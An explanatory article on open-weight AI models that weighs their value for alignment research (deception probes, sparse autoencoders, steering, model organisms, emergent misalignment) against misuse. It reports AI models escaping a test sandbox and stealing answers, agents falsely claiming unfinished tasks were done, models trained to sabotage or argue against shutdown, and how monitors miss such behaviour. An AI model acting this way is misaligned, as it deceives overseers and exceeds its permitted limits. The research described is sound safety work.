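# Open-weight AI models: what releasing them gives alignment research and what it costs in protection against misuse

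## What is an open-weight release, and why does it divide safety researchers?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, has billions or even trillions of them. Some developers publish their models' weights, while others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. AI safety researchers disagree about when publishing is wise, because published weights let people outside the developer study how a model works and why it misbehaves, but also let anyone remove the protections that the developer put in.

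### What a download contains

On 23 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI began offering its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to Moonshot's servers and get text back. Willison (2026) wrote that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the weights were promised for 4 November. For those twelve days Kimi was a closed model, one that outsiders can use only through the developer's website, app or API. Moonshot then put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

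The files consist almost entirely of numbers, called weights. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model from December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). At one byte each, they would fill a little over a terabyte. To use the model, a user loads the weights into a program that can run them, such as the popular SGLang or vLLM. The program cuts the user's text into short pieces (tokens), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a long series of layers that multiply them by the weights and combine the results. The last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This all happens on the user's own machine or a rented one, where the developer doesn't see it.

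Far more people can download a large model than can run it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best model that fits on a single server ten points below the top of a capability index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip twenty-three points below. Anyone with money can narrow that gap by renting machines.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which Hall describes as imprecise shorthand in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. A fully open-source model also comes with its training code and data, under a licence that lets people freely use and change it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Some other releases are more complete, such as a Swiss public consortium's model, which came with its weights,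 data and code. The missing data matters to safety research because someone with only the weights can examine what a model does now but will often struggle to find out which part of its training caused that behaviour.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, places release options on a scale. At one end are models that outsiders cannot use, followed by chat apps and APIs, then downloadable weights, and finally weights released with code and data. Safety researchers argue most about the step from API access to downloadable weights, which a developer cannot reverse.

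### Misuse, misalignment and the safeguards against them

Misuse means using a model for a harmful purpose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In this case the model does what the user asks, and the fault lies with the user.

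In misalignment, the problem comes from the model itself, which pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had asked for hacking only inside the test, but the models found an unknown flaw in software there, used it to get online, broke into Hugging Face and took the test answers from its database (OpenAI, 2026).

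Developers try to prevent misuse with two kinds of safeguards. Built-in safeguards, such as a tendency to refuse requests for malware, are trained into the weights. External safeguards run outside the model on the provider's machines and include filters on questions and answers, account monitoring, and bans. OpenAI had relaxed both for its test because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The tested models refused fewer hacking requests than the public versions, and the company had left off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity.

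Once a model's weights are released, users can run it without the developer's external safeguards. The developer can publish its filters alongside the model, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable, and a user can simply not run them. Built-in safeguards are released with the weights, but anyone able to change the weights can train them away.

### What alignment researchers do with a model

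Alignment research is the work of finding, explaining and preventing misalignment. Much of it depends on a few techniques and ideas that are difficult or impossible to apply through an API.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, which changes its weights. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its contracts, and a safety researcher might do it to see whether bad behavior learned in one subject spreads to others. Some providers let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, but the provider decides what training to accept and keeps the resulting weights.

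Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one question to the next, they change with every word. An ordinary API returns the answer and leaves the activations on the provider's servers.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its weights and activations. For example, a researcher might investigate whether a model has recognised that it is being tested when its answers don't reveal this. This work requires access to the weights and activations, known as white-box access. An API mostly offers black-box access, which is limited to inputs and outputs.

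A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve as stand-ins for other species. One team might train a model to lie about a single subject, then give it to a second team that has to identify the subject. Because the first team knows the answer, it can tell whether the second team's method worked, which nobody can do with a model whose flaws are unknown.

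### One kind of access for researcher and attacker

Anyone who has a model's weights can read them, record every activation and change any number without anyone's permission. Alignment researchers want open-weight releases for this access, and so do attackers. A researcher can fine-tune a model to deceive in order to test a lie detector on it, and a criminal can use the same weights and training software with different data to make the model write better malware.

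Bengio and colleagues describe both benefits and risks of open weights. Open weights let more people study a model, test it for weaknesses and improve it, which makes it more likely (though not certain) that someone finds a harmful flaw. Groups that can't afford to train a large model can adapt one to a minority language or to medical notes, and keep sensitive data on their own machines. The same access also lets malicious users more easily remove the safeguards and use the model to cause harm. They may also use it to look for weaknesses in similar closed models without being monitored by the provider. Many users will lack the skill or motive to do this, so the worry is mainly about the determined ones.

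Nothing in the weights file checks who is using it or why. A licence can forbid harmful uses, and Meta's Llama models have come with restrictive conditions. Such terms restrain people who fear a lawsuit, but they do little to stop an anonymous criminal with a copy on his own computer.

Providers can see a user's account name and record of requests, but they still often fail to tell legitimate users from attackers. Hugging Face encountered this problem when it investigated the July break-in. Its engineers had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first sent them to leading models through commercial APIs. The requests contained many real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked them, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The engineers then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model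 from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

That was emergency security work, not alignment research, but some academics face similar obstacles. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to researchers working on defensive security, but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get.

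A provider can correct this sort of mistake, however. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defenders. A provider can also withdraw a model. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which was being downloaded over three million times a month by Casper and colleagues' count. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but existing copies keep working.

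### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models become more useful to both alignment researchers and attackers as they become more capable. If they were years behind the best closed models, they would be poor stand-ins for the systems that alignment researchers worry about, and attackers would gain little from them.

Open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. The newest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), takes an open model's score on a capability index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and a lag of 177 days. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.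 The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases better weights; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case open models are further behind the strongest models in existence.

Three months is probably the short end of the range. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open models lagged by an average of four months on its own index between January and May 2026. The lag in hacking ability is more directly relevant to misuse. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that the best open model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had measured a lag of four to seven months for slightly older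 models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One plausible reason is that public questions get into training data and inflate the scores.

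The gap between open and closed models also depends on the length of the task. In the scores that Amazon (2026) published with its model Ergo, Kimi beats Claude Fable 5.2 on one public coding test, by 77.9 to 75.2. On Amazon's own set of very long tasks, Ergo is the best open model but scores only 20.5, against 72.6 for Fable 5.2. Amazon has a commercial interest in Ergo, but these figures do little to promote it. They suggest that open models are weakest at long stretches of independent work, which is what OpenAI's models were doing when they broke into Hugging Face. *The Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), puts the gap at three to twelve months depending on the capability, and that wide range seems about right.

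The Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, were open-weight, and that seven of those eight were Chinese. Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have also released weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable models closed.

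### What the disagreement is about

Few people in this debate deny that open weights help research or that they help attackers. Casper and colleagues list the dangers at length, but they also credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 model with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. Casper's co-authors include staff of both Hugging Face and the UK's AI Security Institute. People disagree about how much open weights help each side, and about what would happen if a given developer did not release its weights.

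Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, thinks this is overstated. He told The Next Web (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*) that the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

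Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restraint by American companies would achieve much. He told Hall that once capable models are freely available, malicious people can get what they need from developers elsewhere. His argument is based on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other tools. If an equally capable model is already on the internet, releasing a second one adds little risk. But Bengio and colleagues warn that these increments can accumulate, so the total risk may grow substantially even if each release looks acceptable compared with the previous one.

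## How do open weights let outsiders study a model's internals?

One interpretability study illustrates what white-box access adds. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent's activations contain signs of deception before the agent writes anything false. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file reader or a web search. Their agent ran on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion weights.

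### From inputs to a changed behaviour

Researchers first need inputs that sometimes produce the behaviour they want to study. Li and colleagues gave the agent tasks it could not finish, for example because a download tool did not work or a file did not exist. In some runs the agent reported the failure. In others it invented a file or guessed at the contents and presented the job as done, although nobody had told it to deceive. The team kept 2,000 runs, half of them honest, and set 500 aside for testing. An ordinary API is good enough for this step. It is less convenient when researchers want to write the beginning of the model's answer themselves, as some studies of lying do, because not every provider allows it.

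Next, the researchers record the activations. The program that runs the model already computes them for every token at every layer, so anyone running it on their own machine can save them with a few extra lines of code. Even Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, has 26 layers, each with 1,152 activations per token. Li and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens of each response, and then over all the steps before the agent first showed whether it would be honest. A typical API doesn't provide activations. It offers at most scores for a few of the most likely next tokens, which is often too little. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) used open-weight models to measure which answer a model favoured before the model generated any text.

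Researchers then look for a pattern in the activations that goes with the behaviour. The simplest method is to average the activations for each kind of answer and subtract one average from the other. Suppose a model had two activations instead of thousands. Two honest answers give (3, 2) and (5, 2), and two deceptive answers give (1, 5) and (1, 7). The honest average is (4, 2) and the deceptive average is (1, 6). Subtracting the deceptive average from the honest one gives (3, −4), which points from deceptive towards honest. Dividing by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the direction (0.6, −0.8).

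Researchers score an activation along this direction by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. The honest average scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.8. The deceptive average scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 6 = −4.2, so the halfway point is −1.7. If a new answer gives the activation (2, 5), its score is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 5 = −2.8, which is on the deceptive side.

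Scores from a real model can separate just as cleanly. *Four Bridges* (2026), a study of deception in a game between several agents, reports scores from layer 32 of Qwen3.6-27B. Honest examples averaged 2.617 and dishonest ones −2.762, with the dividing line at 0.0012. The lowest honest score was 1.30 and the highest dishonest score was −1.34. The direction came from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that looks for the direction that best separates two groups. Researchers call the resulting classifier a probe. However, these scores are for the examples used to train the probe, and such a clean separation often shrinks on new material.

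Li and colleagues built a more elaborate detector, which compares a new run with stored honest and deceptive ones. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random deceptive run as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 50%. Their detector reached 89.4% using all the steps before the agent revealed its deception, and 90.4% without the last seven of those steps. At the very start of a run, the average was 51.2%, barely better than guessing, but after ten steps it had risen to 80.0%.

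A detector can do this well by picking up something that merely accompanies deception, such as a harder task. To check for this, researchers change the pattern while the model is running, which they call steering. In the small example, adding half the arrow, (1.5, −2), to the activation (2, 5) gives (3.5, 3). The score rises from −2.8 to −0.3, past the halfway point, and the later layers compute from the altered numbers. An ordinary API doesn't allow this. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering the open-weight Qwen3-30B-Thinking to suppress its awareness of being tested, and states that the same experiment was not feasible on the closed Claude-4.5-Haiku or on DeepSeek-R1. R1's weights are public, but there are 671 billion of them, so the obstacle was probably hardware.

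Finally, the researchers check whether the behaviour has changed. Li and colleagues steered only the runs their detector had flagged, and 56% of the selected deceptive runs then ended honestly. Such a result needs a control, because any large disturbance may change a model's behaviour. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, provided one for Llama-3.1-70B. In scenarios where the model had made something up without being told to lie, steering along one direction made 96.6% of the answers honest, and steering along another made 86.2% honest. Random directions of the same strength made 35% honest on average. The sample was small (the percentages fit 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios), but the gap is too wide to attribute to chance.

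Luikham also found that the best token for detecting a lie differs from the best one for preventing it. At the last token of the prompt, a probe for uninstructed lies was right only 53% of the time, barely above chance, yet directions taken from that token steered the model most effectively. A probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence about what causes a behaviour, and researchers who can read activations but not change them would miss the steering result.

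Luikham, an independent researcher, ran these experiments through NDIF, a service that hosts open-weight models and gives researchers remote access to their internals. NDIF can offer Llama because Meta published the weights. A public release can therefore help people who can't afford to run the model themselves.

Studying a model's internals is most useful when its answers mislead. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined whether open models can tell a test from real use. Rewording the prompts pushed the accuracy of one model's answers below chance, but a probe trained only on the original wording still separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Someone who saw only the answers would have concluded that the model could no longer tell tests from real use.

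### Sparse autoencoders

Averaging and subtracting works only for a behaviour the researcher already has examples of, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. An SAE is a small additional network trained on the activations at one place in a model. The idea is that a model represents far more concepts than it has activations at a layer by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few directions at a time. The SAE is meant to recover those directions, usually called features.

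It has an encoding step and a decoding step:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the list of activations for one token. The matrix E turns it into a much longer list with one number per feature, and b is a list of offsets. The function σ sets a number to zero if it is below that feature's threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The result, f, records how strongly each feature is present. Each column of the matrix D is one feature's direction. The decoder adds up these columns in the amounts given by f, then adds a second list of offsets, c, to produce x̂, the rebuilt activations.

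Training adjusts both matrices, the offsets and the thresholds to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the nonzero features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without that penalty, the SAE could rebuild any activation by mixing hundreds of features, and none of them would mean much alone.

For example, an SAE with three features, each with a threshold of 0.5, might receive the activation (1.3, 1.5). If the encoder computes 0.1, 2.0 and 0.3, the SAE keeps only the 2.0. If that feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the offsets in c are zero, the reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6), with a squared error of 0.02 and a penalty for one active feature. Real SAEs are much bigger. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) applied one to Gemma 3 4B that turns each activation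 of 2,560 numbers into 16,384 features.

The training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers read the passages on which it is most active, or have another language model describe what those passages have in common. They can then steer the model by adding the feature's column of D to the activations.

### Gemma Scope and what outsiders did with it

Training a probe takes little computation. Training a full set of SAEs takes so much that few people outside large companies could attempt it, and some of the most ambitious early sets were trained on closed models, so outsiders could not build on them. Google DeepMind addressed this in 2024 by releasing Gemma Scope, a free set of SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. It covers every layer of the versions with 2 and 9 billion weights and three layers of the 27-billion version. The set contains more than 400 SAEs with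 over 30 million features in total (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Gemma Scope*, 2024). Training them took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and storing the activations took about 20 pebibytes of disk space.

Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025, covering every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, in both the basic and the chat versions. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also describes a second kind of tool, the transcoder. An SAE rebuilds the activations at one point, while a transcoder imitates what part of a layer does to them, so researchers can trace how one feature produces another later in the model. The two smallest models also have transcoders that span all their layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over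 a trillion parameters.

So outsiders who use these tools depend both on the release of Gemma's weights and on a company's willingness to spend heavily on tools and give them away, which may not last. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team had "deprioritized fundamental research" on tools like SAEs, though it hoped others would find them useful. The largest Gemma 3 model is also about a fortieth of the size of Amazon's Ergo.

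The most substantial alignment result from outsiders concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. To find out which features are responsible, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on good advice in the same fields. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17% to 35% of the time, and those trained on good advice almost never did.

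The team then ran both versions of each model on 44 prompts, passed the activations through SAEs (Gemma Scope's for the two Gemma models), and looked for features that were stronger in the misaligned version. They steered with about 30 candidates per model, including features that the harmful training had weakened. One feature in Gemma 3 27B is normally active on text that urges a chatbot to become "evil" or "uncensored". Strengthening it in an aligned model made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after harmful fine-tuning. In the Gemma 2 model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for polite uncertainty instead cut misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%.

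Vetter and colleagues also steered with randomly chosen features, which almost never produced coherent misaligned answers. That makes it hard to dismiss the result as a side effect of disturbing the model. But only a fifth of the candidate features they had picked for their suggestive descriptions induced misalignment, so a feature's description is little more than a reasonable place to start looking.

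In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Chopra, another independent researcher, used Gemma Scope 2 to study what ordinary fine-tuning changes inside a model. Chopra trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, including arithmetic and refusing harmful requests. The activations before and after training pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means identical. The SAE features differed far more, with similarity falling to 0.557 at a late layer after training on logical inference. Fine-tuning may therefore change more than the raw activations suggest. Part of the drop could also come from the SAE itself, since it was trained on the original model and its thresholds can switch a feature on or off after only a small shift in activations.

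### Reading the large reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1 gave outsiders a reasoning model to study, one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Many safety researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading this text, but that depends on whether it reflects what is going on inside the model.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on the full 671-billion-weight R1 and on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. At points throughout the written reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final choice. They used a probe to read the activations, a prompt to cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once, and a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge from the text so far whether the model had settled on an answer.

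On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice accurately almost from the start, long before the Gemini monitor could find it in the text. When R1 was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe put its confidence in its eventual answer above 90% before the reasoning had begun. Yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. For R1 it was 0.417 on recall and 0.012 on science. For gpt-oss-120b it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions that model's text revealed its answer later than its internals did.

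Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were about twice as frequent in responses where the probe did not show high confidence throughout, so R1 usually seems to be uncertain when it writes that it is having second thoughts. Committing early to an answer on a history question is also very different from concealing a plan. But the experiment does show that a monitor reading only the text can be late to detect the answer a model has settled on, even when the model has no apparent reason to hide anything.

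An outsider could not have run the probe on a closed model, because it needs the model's activations. Forcing answers doesn't need activations, but it does require control over the reasoning text, and several providers of closed models show customers only a summary of that text. Simple probes that used one token at a time performed near chance. Boppana and colleagues succeeded only with a type that combines information from many tokens, and if they had tried only the simple probes, they might have concluded that there was nothing to find.

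In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, reached 70% to 80% accuracy on those above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason like R1. Alignment researchers therefore have a reason to want large open models, since small ones may lack the representations of deception they want to study. Boxo and colleagues also found many directions that carried information about deception, from 20 in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model to nearly 100 in some larger models, so blocking a single "lying direction" might leave many others.

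### Explanations that fail a test

An explanation of a model's behaviour is faithful if it describes what the model actually computes. Many explanations sound right but are unfaithful, and researchers with access to the weights can still produce them.

Deception probes work very well on the data that produced them but can fail on other data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a standard probe for Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. It averaged 0.689 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On one set, in which pressure led the model to contradict facts it knew, it scored 0.374, so it tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Choosing the best of many probes for each set after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. The wording of the two prompts, one honest and one deceptive, that generated a probe's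 training examples accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer accounted for 3%. Much of what such a probe detects seems to be the kind of deception its makers had in mind.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes two versions of Gemma 3 4B fine-tuned to be hostile in selected situations. A probe on the middle layers caught one version 100% of the time and the other 0% of the time. The version it missed even looked more honest than the original model. The title suggests that the probe missed this version because it was hostile without pretending otherwise, which left no deceit to detect.

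SAE features can be hard to interpret even when they are useful. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used them to protect models against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The features were useful for steering, but among the top-ranked ones in Llama-3.1-8B, one was active on text about free speech and assembly, another had no discernible pattern, and a third was active on stories about musicians, many of which mentioned danger or harm.

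For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They had a language model describe the features, then measured how well the descriptions predicted where each feature would be active. In many settings, the random models' features scored about as well as those from trained models. The random models' features tended to respond to single words, which are easy to describe, while the trained models developed more abstract features in later layers. A high score therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

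This doesn't undermine the steering results, which are based on changes in behaviour and on comparisons with random directions or features. It is a problem for studies that offer only a plausible description. Model organisms, such as those in the AuditBench collection, provide another check.

### What weights leave out

Researchers who find the features behind a behaviour often want to know how those features arose. Vetter and colleagues suspected that the misaligned features they found came from stories and arguments on the web, but the developers of the four models had not published the models' training data. The team instead took a million web documents from the open training data of Olmo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and searched for those that activated the features most.

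They found documents about villains, domination and people justifying harm. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. Training on new questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the same documents did, with up to 10.4% misaligned answers. The documents show what sort of text might have shaped the features, but nobody outside the companies can check whether any of the documents were in the training data.

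Ai2 publishes its Olmo models with their training data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use the checkpoints to see when a behaviour first appeared, and the data to look for what the model was learning from at the time. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that trust in a model requires this evidence and that a developer's assurances cannot replace it. It lists outside studies that needed such evidence. One used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. Others looked at demographic bias in clinical uses and at how models reason about drug names.

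James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, goes further in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). He calls a release of weights alone "open distribution" and wants developers to also publish their code, tools and training data, or at least a thorough, auditable account of the data. Without these, he argues, researchers cannot study how the data shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different groups, and can only observe the finished system from the outside and guess why it behaves as it does.

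That last claim is too strong. Researchers with the weights do look inside, and steering lets them test their guesses. But Landay and Ai2 are right about questions of origin, which matter for alignment because a developer who wants to prevent a flaw needs to know what caused it. Ai2 has an interest in promoting its own approach, and the studies it lists are mostly not about misalignment. The work on random models is a better example. Heap and colleagues needed untrained models to test SAEs, and they got one from Pythia, a family of models whose published checkpoints include the weights from before any training.

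If the training data had been published, the Bonn team could have checked whether the villains were in it. But their question was whether the villains caused the misalignment, and answering that would still have required training one model with those documents and another without them, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford.

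## How do open weights let outsiders train misaligned models for study?

Few outsiders can afford to train a large model from scratch, but many can fine-tune a finished one. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) made the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B misaligned using a single graphics chip of the kind sold in desktop machines. Researchers make most model organisms this way, by fine-tuning an existing model on a narrow set of examples that show or describe the flaw they want to study.

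### Why researchers plant flaws

Researchers who deliberately train a flaw into a model know what the flaw is, so they can check whether an auditor has identified it correctly. When misalignment arises naturally, the right answer is often unknown, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) adds that it is hard to hold other factors constant.

They also need models without the flaw, since an auditor who flags every model will catch every flawed one. Anthropic included both kinds when it tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The test was small, with five models, and the three saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they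 did.

A good control differs from the model organism only in the flaw. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five such pairs built on the open-weight Qwen3-8B. One organism answers practical questions without mentioning a danger in the situation the user describes, and another argues against shutting down AI systems. Both do so only when their instructions suggest that oversight is weak. Each control was trained on the same user prompts as its organism, but with well-behaved answers, so a detector that reacts only to the subject of the prompts will flag the control too.

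### What full control of training adds

Outsiders can train a misaligned model and talk to it through a commercial fine-tuning service. If they have the weights, they can also decide how the training works, examine what it changed, and give the model to other people.

The choice of training method turns out to matter a great deal. The usual cheap method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix of weights W, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses

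W′ = W + sBA

where s is a fixed scale. Suppose W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million weights. B has 5,000 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 5,000 columns. If r, the rank, is 1, training adjusts 10,000 numbers. At rank 32 it adjusts 320,000, while full fine-tuning adjusts all 25 million. Drake and Eberstadt ran LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same examples of insecure code, and only LoRA made Qwen broadly misaligned. A commercial service offers whatever methods the provider has built, so outsiders can make this comparison on a closed model only if its provider happens to support both.

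Researchers with the weights can also track how misalignment develops during training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) saved a copy of each open-weight model every five training steps and tested the copies to see when misalignment appeared. They couldn't get such copies of GPT-4o from OpenAI's service, so they could only change the training settings and test the final model.

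Researchers can subtract the original weights from the new ones to see exactly what training changed. Drake and Eberstadt compared these changes with a direction associated with misaligned answers. After LoRA training on insecure code, the changes lay along that direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance. After full fine-tuning, the figure was 1.4, about the same as for models trained on secure code.

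A LoRA addition is small enough to publish and download easily, and open licences generally allow this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 model organisms, 13 of which came from three other teams. But a fine-tuned GPT-4o stays on OpenAI's servers. Another team can follow the published recipe, as Schreiber and Goldstein did, but it has to pay for the training again and cannot examine the same model.

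### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues made the best-known finding from this kind of work by accident, on a closed model. In 2025 they used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The answers did not mention the security flaws. The model then began giving hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and advocating the eradication of humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment.

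The team asked each model eight open-ended questions and had another language model score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Drake and Eberstadt report that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.7% for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

The eight questions exaggerate the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley's team selected them afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. But the effect is real, because models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that models trained on the same insecure code did not become misaligned either when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes. So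 the apparent intention behind the code also matters.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the GPT-4o result and then extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated the training with a different random seed. Each trained model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times. For an opening about being betrayed by a trusted person, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about confronting the person with a gun.

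Only two models were consistently worse after training on insecure code. On a ten-point scale, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 points below the copy trained on secure code in one run and 4.4 points below in the other. Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points below its secure-code copy. Three other models showed a significant difference in only one run, and the rest showed none.

The saved copies showed that models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. The last copy that still behaved normally had, on average, learned 93% of the task. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that copy came at step 8 of 40. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore call emergent misalignment an avoidable result of training for too long. They had no saved copies of GPT-4o to choose from, so they cut its learning rate (the size of each training step) to 3% of the usual value. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment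 and kept nearly all of the task performance.

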